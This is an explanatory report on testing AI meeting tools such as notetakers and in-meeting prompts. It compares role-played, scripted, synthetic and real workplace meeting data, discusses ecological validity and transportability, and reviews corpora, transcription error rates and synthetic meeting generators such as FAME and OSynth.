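# Testing AI meeting tools in simulated and real workplace settings: what carries over, and what studies with real workplace data add

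## Background: AI meeting tools, simulated tests and the meaning of ecological validity

AI meeting tools are programs that use artificial intelligence to record, summarise or analyse meetings, or to intervene in them. The most familiar are notetakers, which join a video call and send round a summary afterwards. Others display information or ask people questions during the discussion, and some stand in for a person.

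Researchers have tested many of these tools in simulated settings, where someone invented the meeting, the participants' roles, the task or the transcript for the test. The alternative is to use real workplace data, meaning recordings, transcripts, documents or activity records from work that would have happened without the study. A tool may do well in one kind of test and badly in the other, so it matters which parts the testers invented.

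### What the tools do

Notetakers produce a record after the meeting. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes them as applications or devices that use speech recognition and large language models (AI systems that generate text) to record, transcribe and summarise conversations. A typical product is "Take notes for me" in Google's video-call service. It transcribes the call, writes a summary with a list of action items, saves both to a document and emails a recap. Other tools in this group report on behaviour as well as content. *Are We On Track?* (Chen, Scott and colleagues, 2025) discusses MeetingCoach, a research system that gives people suggestions after a meeting about how their conduct affected the group.

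A second group of tools works during the meeting. Chen and colleagues distinguish passive tools from active ones, and built a prototype of each. Their passive prototype is a sidebar that infers the meeting's goals and topics from the live transcript and draws coloured links between them, which people can look at or ignore. Their active prototype interrupts with an on-screen question if nobody has made the goal clear in the first five minutes, or if the talk seems to have drifted, and the participants vote on whether to stop and reflect. A recording is enough to check the accuracy of a notetaker's summary, but not to find out how participants would have reacted to an interruption.

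The third group is agents that speak or collect feedback for people. Such an agent might attend a meeting for an absent employee and answer from notes the employee supplied, or question team members one at a time and bring their views to the group. Tests of these agents must also cover colleagues' reactions, because colleagues have to decide how much weight to give a contribution that nobody in the room made.

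### How widely people use them at work

In a July 2026 survey of 500 employed US adults, 33.4% said an AI notetaker had been present in their work meetings, and another 22.4% could not say whether they had been recorded, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. Kolmogorov Law commissioned the survey through the polling platform Pollfish. With 500 respondents, sampling error alone is about four percentage points in either direction, so the survey supports only a rough estimate of about a third of American workers.

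Being in a meeting with a notetaker is a looser measure than using one, since one person's notetaker covers everyone on the call. The larger surveys measure use, but mostly of AI in general. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of August, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 31% of workers said they had used AI on the job to interpret, translate or summarise information, a category broad enough to include reports and emails as well as meetings.

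The polling firm asked specifically about meeting tools in 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 12% named meeting assistants or transcription tools, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes charts of survey data. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 40% of all employees used AI at least a few times a year in the second quarter of 2025, which would make users of meeting tools roughly 5% of the workforce at that time. Part of the gap between 5% and a third exists because using a tool is different from sitting in a call with one, and part is probably due to growth. According to AllMind AI's *Google Meet adding in-person ‘Take Notes for me’ and Drive ‘projects’* (2026), Google said that year that more than 110 million attendees had used its notetaker in the previous month, 8.5 times as many as a year earlier.

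### Four things that "simulated" can mean

In a role-played meeting, people act out assigned jobs but choose their own words. The best-known examples are in the AMI corpus, a collection of 137 recorded meetings described in *Abstractive Meeting Summarization* (Rennard, Shang and colleagues, 2022). Four participants play the project manager, marketing expert, user interface designer and industrial designer of a fictitious electronics company, and they develop a television remote control over a series of meetings. Their speech is unscripted, so the false starts and half-finished sentences are genuine. But most of the participants had never met before, and Rennard and colleagues think the conversations were too "well-behaved" to represent ordinary meetings. The format does avoid revealing a real company's secrets.

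In a scripted recording, the speakers read from a prepared script, so the tester knows in advance what a correct summary should contain. If the group in the script agrees on a Friday deadline and then moves it to Monday, a correct summary must give the deadline as Monday. The drawback is that people reading aloud interrupt each other less and finish more of their sentences than people who are thinking as they talk.

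In a set-task meeting, the participants appear as themselves and speak freely, but the researcher supplies the problem, such as dividing a budget or ranking job candidates. The participants may be colleagues, who already have habits about who speaks first and who gives way, or strangers, who have to work these out during the meeting. Chen and colleagues observed in 2025 that tools that support meetings are usually tested on strangers with a set task.

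Finally, synthetic meetings are transcripts or recordings generated by an AI model. A tester can generate thousands of them, of any length and on any subject, with no confidential material. However, after a real or role-played meeting, the tester can ask the participants whether the summary missed what mattered to them, which is impossible with a synthetic meeting because it has no participants.

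### Real in one respect, artificial in another

These categories make studies look more uniform than they are. Suppose an accounts team tries out a new tool by spending an hour choosing furniture for an imaginary office. The team members are real colleagues and bring their usual habits, so the manager still talks first and the newest member still waits to hear what she thinks. But no one will use the furniture they choose. Chen and colleagues' study has roughly the opposite profile. They obtained recordings of employees' real meetings and ran their prototypes on them during interviews. The meetings were already over, so nobody could act on the prompts.

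It helps to ask about five features separately:

- **People:** do the participants hold the jobs and relationships that the tool is for?
- **Task:** would they have done this work without the study?
- **Stakes:** does anyone have to live with the outcome?
- **History:** do they share earlier meetings and unfinished business?
- **Timing:** does the tool reach them while they can still act on it?

The scores below are judgements about a typical study of each design, and individual studies will differ.

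| Design | People | Task | Stakes | History | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcript | No | No | No | No | No |
| Scripted recording | No | No | No | No | No |
| Role-played meetings (AMI) | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
| Strangers on a set task, live tool | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Colleagues on an invented task, live tool | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Workers' own recorded meeting, tool added later | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
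| Tool offered at random to teams in ordinary work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AMI groups score "partly" for history because they met several times about the same product, so a later meeting could refer back to an earlier one. The colleagues with the imaginary office score "partly" for stakes because, although the decision is imaginary, their reputations with each other are real.

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because their importance depends on what is being tested. Testing whether a summariser copes with unexplained references to last month's meeting requires history but not live timing. Testing interruptions requires live timing and can mostly be done without history.

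Stakes and history are probably the hardest features of a workplace meeting to reproduce, because much of what goes on is never on the agenda. Scott, Tankelevitch and Rintel (2024), in *Mental Models of Meeting Goals*, interviewed 21 employees of a global technology company. Some treated a meeting as a means to an outcome, while others treated it as an end in itself: a list of topics to talk through, a chance to connect with people, or a way to block out time. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that attendees often understand a meeting's purpose differently from its stated one, and that recurring meetings also serve for bonding and for getting noticed in the organisation. In a set-task experiment, all participants get the same goal, usually in writing. It is therefore easier for software to infer a meeting's goal from the conversation in the laboratory than in a real workplace.

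### Internal, external and ecological validity

An invented experiment can illustrate the three terms researchers use for what can go right or wrong in these tests. A researcher recruits forty groups of strangers and asks each group to agree on a made-up budget. A coin toss decides which groups get a tool that displays a question when the discussion goes off topic. The groups with the tool finish in 30 minutes on average, and the others take 36.

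Internal validity is how well the study shows that the tool caused the six-minute difference. It is fairly good here because the researcher assigned the tool at random and gave every group the same task. It would have been much worse if groups had chosen whether to use the tool, since those that asked for it might already have been more organised.

External validity is how far the result holds for other people, tasks, settings and times. It includes, for example, whether the tool would also save six minutes for a hospital's planning committee, or for the same groups in their tenth week of seeing its questions.

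Ecological validity, in its common modern sense, is how closely a study resembles the setting it is meant to inform. An experiment in which strangers discuss a made-up budget does not closely resemble the meetings of a finance department that is thinking of buying an AI meeting tool. Its result could still apply to that department if the tool works through something that strangers and accountants have in common. Close resemblance to one setting also does not guarantee that a result will apply to others, so a study of one finance team's real meetings could have excellent ecological validity for that team but be of little use to a sales team.

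### The dispute over "ecological validity"

The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term "ecological validity" with a different meaning, in his work on how people infer what they cannot perceive directly. *The Reality of "Real-Life" Neuroscience*, a commentary on realism in brain research, uses the example of judging a stranger's age from cues such as grey hair. For Brunswik, the ecological validity of grey hair is its correlation with actual age. Its correlation with the observer's guesses is called "cue utilization", and the match between the guesses and the actual ages is called "achievement". In a town where most people dye their hair, grey hair has low ecological validity, and an observer who relies on it will guess badly.

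In this sense, only a cue can have ecological validity, not an experiment. The idea still applies to meeting tools, because software that flags drifting conversations also relies on cues, such as how long ago anyone mentioned the agenda. That cue could indicate drift well among strangers with an instruction sheet but poorly among colleagues who know the agenda and never mention it.

Brunswik used a different term, "representative design", for the principle that experiments should represent the conditions to which researchers want to generalise. *Keep it real*, a defence of naturalistic experiments, recounts his complaint that psychologists apply a "double standard": they sample people to generalise to a population, but generally do not sample tasks and stimuli in the same way. A meeting researcher who followed Brunswik would list the meetings a company holds and sample from them, instead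 of writing one budget problem and recruiting two hundred people to solve it.

Researchers disagree about how the first term took on the meaning of the second. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, follow an earlier critic, Hammond, in saying that later writers conflated the two ideas. *Assessing the ecological validity of soundscape reproduction in different laboratory settings* instead traces the modern meaning to James Gibson, another psychologist of perception. It breaks that meaning into representative participants, representative conditions, and a task that requires the same kind of thinking as the everyday situation.

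Holleman and colleagues object mainly to how the term is used now by researchers, who they say dismiss experiments as lacking ecological validity without saying what is missing. They find the same fault in a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike had timed how long hungry cats took to escape from boxes that opened when the cat pushed a latch. Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike answered that Mills had pointed to no concrete fault in the set-up: "He simply names them unnatural."

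"Real-world" has the same problem when researchers use it as praise. Holleman and colleagues cite a study in which pairs baking a cake together seldom looked at each other. The study's researchers wrote that they could not generalise about how much people look at their partners in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues reply that real-world interaction is not a single category. People may look at each other differently when they bake cakes, share meals or sit in waiting rooms. Similarly, a tool that prompts people to reconsider their goals could be welcome in a ten-minute daily check-in but disastrous in a tense negotiation with a supplier, though both are real meetings. The loose usage persists. *Mapping ecological paradigms in educational psychology*, a review of research from 2013 to 2025, found that 10 studies, 14.1% of its sample, used "ecological" mainly to signal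 real-world relevance.

*Keep it real* also reports Brunswik's point that tight laboratory control can mislead, because experimenters who reduce a situation to a few hand-picked variables tend to impose relationships among them that do not occur in nature. In a set-task meeting, for instance, everyone may have read the same page of facts, whereas at work the person who talks most about a project is often the one who knows most about it. Holleman and colleagues could accept this point. They ask researchers to specify the context they care about and then say how the study represents it.

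This report uses "ecological validity" in its modern sense, to mean how closely a study's people, task, materials and setting match the situation the study is meant to inform. The same experiment can therefore have high ecological validity for one purpose and low for another. Forty groups of strangers are a poor match for a finance department's weekly meeting, but they would be reasonable for testing a tool designed for a newly formed committee's first meeting.

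## Theory: why a tool's effect may change between a simulated and a real meeting

A hypothetical meeting tool asks people what they want from the discussion. When they have time to think about the question, the tool raises their rating of the meeting by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. When they are in a rush, they dismiss the question and the rating stays the same. Researchers test the tool in a laboratory where every group has plenty of time, and measure an improvement of 0.6 points. The tool is then bought by a company where people have time to engage with it in only 30% of meetings, so the average improvement there is 0.18 points.

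The tool works the same way in the laboratory and the company. Its average effect differs because the two hold different mixes of meetings, not because anyone made a mistake.

### Reweighting a laboratory result

The company could have predicted its result by taking the tool's effect in each type of meeting, multiplying it by that type's share of meetings at work, and adding up the products:

E(work) = Σ E(z) × p(z)

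Here z is a type of meeting, E(z) is the tool's effect in meetings of that type, p(z) is the type's share of meetings at work, and Σ means "add up over all types". With two types, the sum is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) = 0.18. The company would need to know that the tool does nothing for people in a rush, so the researchers would have to test some rushed groups too.

*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) shows when this kind of calculation is valid. The paper uses the term "transportability" for whether researchers can apply a causal effect from an experiment to a population that they can only observe. In its main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New Yorkers are older on average, so the researchers weight each group's effect by the share of New Yorkers in that group.

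The correction can be large. Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, reanalysed an experiment in northern Uganda in which the government gave cash grants to randomly selected young applicants. The grants raised vocational training by an estimated 337 hours. The estimate fell to 207 hours after Huang reweighted the sample to match the region's population on traits such as age, gender and education.

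The formula assumes that the effect within each type is the same in both places. This assumption can easily fail if the types are only stand-ins for what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim illustrate this with a trial that records language skill instead of age. New Yorkers may be older or younger than Angelenos with the same language skill, so they may respond differently to the treatment. Meeting length is a similar stand-in for time pressure. Half an hour is plenty of time for a laboratory group with one problem to solve, but not for a department with twelve agenda items.

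The tool can also change the mix of unhurried and rushed meetings. Suppose people rate unhurried meetings 4.0 without the tool and 4.6 with it, and rate rushed meetings 3.0 either way. If 30% of meetings are unhurried, the tool raises the average from 3.30 to 3.48, a gain of 0.18. But answering the tool's questions takes time. If this cuts the share of unhurried meetings to 20%, the average with the tool is only 3.32, a gain of 0.02.

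Pearl and Bareinboim record their assumptions in "selection diagrams", which are maps of causes and effects with a marker at each point where the two settings might differ. Leaving out a marker means assuming that this part works the same way in both settings. If there are markers everywhere, nothing carries over. They complain that researchers usually list "threats" to external validity and rarely state the assumptions that would justify generalising, because listing threats looks prudent and stating assumptions invites criticism. But the assumptions are more useful to a company buying meeting tools, because it can check a claim such as "the effect depends on time pressure but not on rank" against its own meetings.

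### When a type of meeting never occurred in the laboratory

Now suppose that all the laboratory groups consisted of equals, but 40% of the company's meetings include the participants' manager. Leaving time pressure aside, the formula becomes (0.6 × 0.6) + (m × 0.4), where m is the tool's effect in meetings with a manager. The experiment contains no information about m. Reweighting can't fix this, because it only counts some of the observed groups more heavily than others, and none of them included a manager. Recruiting more groups of equals would not help either.

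Statisticians call this an overlap violation. The Ugandan experiment has one too, because everyone in it had filled in a grant application and passed a screening. Huang points out that even a perfect measure of motivation would not solve the problem, since unmotivated people never entered the experiment. She lists differences in context, such as place, time and institutions, among the possible causes.

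Researchers can limit their claim to meetings among equals, or they can ask how badly the tool would have to perform in the missing cases to overturn the result. Huang develops the second approach and shows that the error depends on the share of cases missing and on how much their absence changes the effect. In the example, the tool would have to lower ratings by 0.9 points in meetings with managers to cancel its benefit elsewhere, which seems unlikely. If managers attended 80% of meetings, a drop of only 0.15 points would cancel the benefit.

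A type can also be present in the sample but rare. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) therefore divides a target population into unrepresented, underrepresented and well-represented groups. If two of forty laboratory groups had included a manager, reweighting would be possible, but 40% of the estimate would depend on those two groups and anything unusual about them.

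### How people behave when researchers are watching

In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* (2007), the economists Steven Levitt and John List examine why people behave differently in the laboratory and in the field. They name five influences on participants besides money: moral considerations, scrutiny by others, the context of the decision, who chose to take part, and the size of the stakes. In their model, people trade off wealth against the moral cost of an action, and scrutiny raises that cost for selfish actions. Laboratory participants know that researchers are watching, so they should usually look more generous than they would elsewhere.

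List had tested this with sports card dealers. In the laboratory, dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules did not require it. He then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers did not know they were in an experiment. At the show, dealers gave better cards for higher offers only when the buyer could have the card checked and might come back.

Levitt and List expect the problem to be worst where behaviour has a strong moral component. Most meeting tools do not call for generosity, but answering a tool's question is a small act of cooperation, and participants who know a researcher is watching probably dismiss fewer questions than they would at work. The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Levitt and List note that some natural settings involve more scrutiny than a laboratory, and a call with one's manager may well be one of them.

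### Causes that a better model could remove

Some causes of a gap between laboratory and workplace results lie in the AI model, so a test from 2023 may overstate today's gap.

Specialised vocabulary is probably the clearest reason a tool may perform differently in a real meeting than in a simulated one. Teams refer to projects by code names, to customers by initials and to "the second tab" of a spreadsheet without describing it. In a set task, the instruction sheet usually gives everything the tool needs in ordinary words, so laboratory tests tend to overstate how accurate its summaries will be at work. Access to related documents can have the opposite effect, because a tool at work may be able to read the invitation, the slides and last month's notes, while a laboratory tool has only the transcript. Better models make fewer mistakes with unfamiliar words, but they still cannot look up a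 code name in a file that the company has not let them open.

If a tool that acts during the conversation needs several seconds to transcribe the talk, analyse it and ask a question, the group may already have moved on. This delay is likely to do more harm among colleagues who know each other well and change topics quickly than among polite strangers, though a lively laboratory group could suffer more than a slow workplace committee. Tests on recordings can hide the problem entirely, because researchers can process the recording in advance. Faster models should remove most of the delay.

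Shared history and unstated goals belong only partly in this group. Laboratory participants lack both, so tests with them tend to overstate how well a tool follows a discussion. At work, "we're not doing March again" could be the most important sentence in the meeting. A capable model with access to the March notes might interpret it correctly. But if a manager called the meeting mainly to find out whether two departments would cooperate, and told nobody, neither the transcript nor the notes would contain that goal. Shared history can also make a tool's errors less harmful, since colleagues will often notice a wrong summary that strangers would believe.

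Researchers can run an old and a new model on the same laboratory and workplace recordings to find out how much of the gap in accuracy between the two settings comes from the model. If the gap narrows with the new model, the old one was part of the cause. This method works only for accuracy, not for people's reactions to a live tool.

### Causes that would remain with a perfect model

Rank and reputation would matter even if the software never made an error. A stranger in a laboratory loses nothing by agreeing that the discussion has drifted, but at work the person who caused the drift may decide on promotions, so people may ignore a prompt they think is right. This lowers the effect of any tool that needs a visible response. However, software could raise a point that a junior employee would not dare to raise, and a test among equals would then understate its value. In a related case, *Opportunities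 and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that hierarchy hindered mediated feedback at a consulting firm, as did doubts about who was behind it.

Time pressure lowers the effect of tools that require attention, as in the 0.18-point example, but it probably raises the effect of tools that save attention. A good summary is more useful to someone with six meetings that day than to a paid participant with nothing else to do.

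When people can choose whether to use a tool, the effect of being offered it differs from the effect of using it. In a laboratory these are often the same, because the researcher tells everyone to use the tool. Medical trials have a milder version of this problem. Ross, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population*, discuss a trial of treatments for opioid addiction in which 72% of the patients assigned to one drug started taking it, compared with 47% in another trial. They think payments and frequent contact with staff probably helped. To predict results in ordinary care, they multiply the trial's rate of adherence by a factor that is usually between 0 and 1. They cannot estimate this factor from their data, so they try a range of values.

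The same adjustment works for a meeting tool. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave office workers an AI assistant, and the share using it each week settled at around 37%. If using a tool adds 0.6 points, not using it adds nothing and 37% of people use it, then offering it adds about 0.22 points on average. The true figure would be higher if the people with most to gain were the most likely to use it, and lower if the keenest users already ran good meetings. If the people who ignore the tool are the same people who are in a rush, applying both this discount and the one for time pressure would count the same loss twice.

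The need to coordinate with colleagues also tends to make a tool's effect smaller at work. An employee can decide alone to read a summary, but can skip the meeting only if others accept that. In a laboratory, the researcher can decide this for everyone. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users spent less time on email but no less time in meetings, which fits this explanation. Early workplace trials could still understate a tool's eventual effect, because few participants have colleagues who also use it. The benefit may grow once a whole team has changed its habits.

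A tool's effect changes over months, but a one-hour session mostly measures people's first reactions. The effect grows as people learn which parts of a summary they can trust, and shrinks as they tire of the tool and stop reading a question they have seen forty times. Levitt and List describe a field experiment by Gneezy and List in which workers who received an unexpected pay rise worked harder for the first few hours, but the difference then disappeared. A better model might delay fatigue by asking fewer pointless questions, but the novelty would still wear off.

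### The case for simulated meetings

Simulation remains useful even after a company gives researchers access to its real meetings. With a scripted recording, researchers know in advance what a tool should report, whereas the participants in a real meeting may disagree about what they decided. Researchers can also run the same recording through every new version of a tool, but they can't repeat a real meeting in which people used the tool live.

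The other advantage of a laboratory study is control. A researcher can give some groups a two-second delay and others a ten-second delay, and keep everything else the same. In a company, people change teams or leave halfway through the study. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) describes the same trade-off in classrooms, where a study is realistic but students who switch classes or drop out can undermine its internal validity.

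Some experiments do not need to resemble the workplace. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that critics often fault experiments for failing to generalise when nobody intended them to. An experiment may test a theory's prediction about what will happen in the laboratory, or show that something can happen even if it rarely does. Levitt and List agree that a first test of a theory may call for an artificial environment.

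For example, a research team might think that prompts about goals work by exposing hidden disagreements. It could secretly give the members of each group different goals and see whether the prompt brings the conflict into the open. This setup is artificial, but it makes the test possible, because in a real meeting the researchers would not know who wanted what. If the prompt failed even under these conditions, the result would count against the theory. Making the laboratory look like an office would add little. According to *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), whether results generalise depends more on the meaning participants give to the situation than on its surface realism.

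The defence is weaker when someone needs to know how large a tool's benefit will be, as a company does when deciding whether to pay for a thousand licences. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most economics experiments aim to establish the direction of an effect, and that direction carries over under much weaker conditions than size does. More of the cause must always push the outcome the same way, and the other differences between the settings must not reverse the relationship. The fall from 0.6 to 0.18 points meets the second condition because the effect shrinks without reversing, but a tool that helps among equals and causes resentment in front of a manager would fail it. The first condition can also fail, since one prompt per meeting could help and ten could be a nuisance.

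The Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab* reports on a study by Greg Mitchell, who assembled 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results across psychology. In 30 of them, about 14%, the field result was the opposite of the laboratory result. Research on workplace behaviour carried over best by a wide margin, and social psychology accounted for most of the reversals. Mitchell's explanation is that workplace psychologists try harder to recreate field conditions in the laboratory. Meeting tools fall somewhere between these two fields, so 14% is at most a rough guide to how often a laboratory test would get the direction of a tool's effect wrong.

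## Test data: role-played, naturally occurring and synthetic meetings

Companies seldom let outsiders record their meetings, mainly because of privacy concerns, so most researchers test transcription and summarising software on a few shared collections of meetings, called corpora. A tool's published accuracy therefore depends partly on how the makers of each corpus found or staged its meetings. In this field, "real" often means only that the recorded speech came from people. In *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition*, Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues (2025) count AMI as "real-world conversational speech", although it includes role-played meetings at an imaginary electronics company.

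### What each collection leaves out

| Collection | Where the meetings come from | Size | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Mostly role-play about designing a remote control | 137 role-played meetings, about 65 hours | Real stakes, a real organisation |
| ICSI | Weekly meetings of research groups | 75 meetings, about 72 hours | Commercial work |
| ELITR | Technical project meetings, in English and Czech | 166 meetings, over 160 hours | Audio, names, some sensitive passages |
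| MeetingBank | City councils | 3,579 hours | Informal talk in small teams |
| NOTSOFAR-1 | Short office conversations, most of them guided by an actor | 315 meetings, about 32 hours | A purpose of the group's own, earlier meetings |

AMI's limits are partly acoustic. Vinnikov, Ivry and colleagues (2024), in *NOTSOFAR-1 Challenge*, point out that it was recorded in only three rooms, with at most four people per meeting. The test set has 16 sessions, so a single session in which the software confuses the speakers can noticeably change the overall score. For summaries, it probably matters more that the design team doesn't belong to a real organisation, so it has slides to refer to but no customers or unfinished projects from the previous year.

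The ICSI corpus contains weekly meetings that research groups at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley recorded of themselves. The participants ranged from undergraduates to professors, so the differences in rank were real. Rennard and colleagues note that participants also relied on shared background knowledge that a summariser may not have access to. This makes ICSI a good test of how a tool handles unexplained references, but the meetings cover specialised subjects, including the ICSI corpus itself.

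ELITR's project meetings are probably the closest of the five to ordinary office work. However, the dataset's creators replaced the names, censored some passages and did not release the audio, so researchers can't use it to test speech recognition or to check whether a notetaker assigns tasks to the right colleague.

MeetingBank avoids the privacy problem because city councils meet in public. It also comes with agendas and earlier meetings, which most corpora lack (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026, *OSynth*). But councillors speak for the record and follow a formal procedure, so a tool that summarises council meetings well could still do poorly on a meeting where engineers interrupt each other.

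The meetings in the NOTSOFAR-1 corpus are closer to a set task than to ordinary work, although the rooms and microphones are realistic and the corpus is useful for testing those. Vinnikov and colleagues describe authentic conversations in about 30 Microsoft conference rooms, and the first letters of the corpus's name stand for "Natural Office Talkers". But according to *The CHiME-8 DASR Challenge* (2024), most of the meetings began with a professional actor, whose job was to "jumpstart" the conversation and guide it around a topic. Each meeting lasted about six minutes. The organisers also made some sessions unusually noisy, or had people walk around and talk beside a whiteboard.

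Staged meetings can still contain a lot of overlapping speech. *MUG* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes 654 Mandarin sessions in which two to four people discussed given topics, with no sensitive information about projects or organisations. Speech overlapped 35% to 42% of the time in the older sessions and around 10% in the newer ones. Much of the difference is probably due to group size, which fell from an average of 3.2 people to 2.1.

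### Transcription errors

Researchers usually measure transcription accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words people said. Rates from different papers are hard to compare, even on one corpus. For AMI, *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* (2025) reports 15.4% for the Canary recogniser, using headset microphones, while Li and Chu (2026), in *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness*, got 32% with Whisper. To isolate the effect of the type of meeting, researchers have to run the same software on role-played and naturally occurring meetings.

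*On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* reports speech recognisers' error rates on AMI and on a set of earnings calls, in which companies present their results to investors. Canary's error rate rose from 15.4% on AMI to 21.8% on the calls. But Seamless's fell from 36.3% to 30.7%, and a compressed version of Whisper scored about 18.5% on both. So a buyer can't apply one fixed correction to every AMI score. Earnings calls are also unusual meetings, since much of the talk is prepared and people mostly speak one at a time.

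Cornell and colleagues reviewed competitions in which teams ran the same systems on several kinds of conversation. Even the best systems had error rates above 30% on dinner parties, while the best rate on NOTSOFAR-1's office conversations was around 11%. These rates also count words that the software credits to the wrong speaker. Acoustics could account for much of the gap between the natural dinner talk and the guided office talk, because the dinner guests moved between rooms and were recorded for more than two hours.

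Synthetic speech is much easier to transcribe than recorded meetings. *MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in group conversations, reports a word error rate of 6.6% on its synthetic audio and 21.7% on AMI. The synthetic recordings have no background noise or overlapping speech, while AMI has 24.5% overlap. They also leave out long silences, so the average gap between speakers is 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds in AMI. The averages are almost the same if only gaps under a second count. On the synthetic audio, a tool that waits for a pause before it speaks would rarely have to tell whether a person has finished or is thinking.

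Cornell and colleagues found that on NOTSOFAR-1, summaries from transcripts with error rates above 50% were roughly as good as those from the best transcripts, because language models can work out a lot from context. Doing so is probably easier in a six-minute conversation about one topic than in an hour-long meeting. The effect of errors on summaries also depends on which words the software gets wrong, as the results for names below show.

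### Few direct comparisons of summaries

Researchers have rarely run the same summariser on both role-played and naturally occurring workplace meetings and reported the errors separately for each. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks or from collections that mix the two kinds of meeting.

Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, tested how well three AI assistants answered questions about 20 meetings, drawn from AMI, academic research groups and parliaments. GPT-5.2-chat gave a faulty answer to 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 10.1% and GPT-4.1-mini to 15.3%. The researchers used a program that learned from earlier failures which questions to try next, so these rates don't show how often the assistants fail in everyday use. In a separate comparison, the program found 2.5 times as many failures as random questions did.

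The choice of model can triple the error rate on the same transcripts. That is enough to hide a difference between role-played and office meetings, so the pooled rates do not show whether role-played meetings are easier. Better transcription would not remove most of the errors. The assistants all worked from written transcripts, and over 60% of their errors were overconfident paraphrases, unjustified quantities, or statements credited to the wrong speaker.

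Li and Chu come closest to a matched comparison. They asked language models to rate how effective each part of a meeting was, and compared the ratings with those of trained human annotators. Most of the meetings were role-played ones from AMI, but some were AMI's unscripted discussions without assigned roles. The correlation between the models' ratings and the human ratings was 0.58 to 0.66 for the role-played meetings, depending on the model, but only 0.18 to 0.46 for those without assigned roles.

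All six models did much worse on meetings that were not role-played. The best and worst models kept their ranks, but Llama 3.3 fell from second to fifth. Relative performance was therefore less consistent than Li and Chu suggest, and a company that chose a model from the role-played results alone could have chosen badly.

The discussions without roles were about choosing films and moving offices, so they were not ordinary work. They also had less structure, and Li and Chu say that even people found it hard to divide them into topics. The human ratings may have been less reliable there, which would lower the correlation even if the models were just as good. The study suggests that a clear scenario makes meetings easier for software to judge, but it can't show how much harder a real budget meeting would be.

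### How researchers generate a synthetic meeting

The simplest method is to ask a language model to write a whole meeting. The result tends to be repetitive, and every character can draw on everything the model knows. Kirstein, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *You need to MIMIC to get FAME*, tried to avoid this by giving each participant a separate copy of the model and different information. They produced 500 meetings in English and 300 in German, using GPT-4o and Wikipedia articles. Their method has seven stages:

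1. The model extracts topics from an article and writes a summary of the meeting to come.
2. It invents participants with different jobs, opinions and ways of speaking. Each gets only some paragraphs of the article, so they have to rely on each other.
3. It turns the summary into an outline of scenes, one for each main topic.
4. The copies of the model take turns to speak. Each speaker nominates the next one and can call a vote on ending the scene.
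5. Another copy checks the scene for naturalness and accuracy, and can have it redone up to three times.
6. Each scene has a 25% chance of an interruption, such as a phone call.
7. A final edit removes repetition and stiff language, adds hesitations, and may introduce minor disagreements if everyone agrees too readily.

Six annotators then rated samples of the synthetic meetings, known as FAME, alongside recorded ones. FAME's English meetings got a median of 4.5 out of 5 for naturalness, the same as AMI and ICSI. Meetings that a single model wrote in one go got 3. However, the parliamentary meetings got 5, so a high rating evidently does not mean a meeting resembles office work. The researchers also surveyed 100 frequent meeting attendees about behaviour such as conflict and displays of power. FAME came within one point of their answers, a fairly loose match on a five-point scale.

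Synthetic meetings can be harder to summarise than recorded ones. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE*, Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran the same summarisers on FAME's synthetic meetings and on a collection of recorded meetings from AMI, ICSI and parliaments. They scored the severity of errors out of 5. For a standard method, made-up content scored 4 on FAME and 3 on the recorded meetings, and irrelevant content scored 3 and 2. This may be because participants discussing an encyclopaedia article pack in more facts than people at work do. With the researchers' own method, which extracts facts before writing the summary, all four scores fell to 1, so the gap depended on the summariser as well as on the data.

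FAME's participants have no employer and no history of earlier work. Porada and colleagues at the notetaking company Otter.ai tried to supply both with OSynth, released in October 2026. It contains 570 hours of synthetic audio from 2,126 meetings across 160 invented organisations.

For each organisation, a language model creates the staff, their reporting lines and the current projects. It then plans which projects advance over several weeks, what people decide and which tasks they take on. It uses this plan to generate a calendar, emails, documents and slides, and finally the conversations. It writes the conversations in date order, so if the staff postpone a launch on Tuesday, the model has a record of that decision when it writes Thursday's meeting. A speech generator then turns the transcripts into audio, with a consistent voice for each employee.

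Before the audio stage, the transcripts go through a realism check. One model rewrites the conversation in the style of an AMI excerpt, for example by dropping a topic halfway or letting the meeting trail off. A model from another company then compares the result with a different AMI excerpt and tries to identify the synthetic one. If it succeeds, it lists the features that revealed the synthetic transcript, and a third model revises the text, up to five times. When Porada and colleagues used models from a single family for all three jobs, the second model usually accepted the first version, even though it still had obvious flaws.

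As with a scripted recording, the researchers know the right answers, so they can check a notetaker's list of tasks against the plan.

### Testing OSynth's realism

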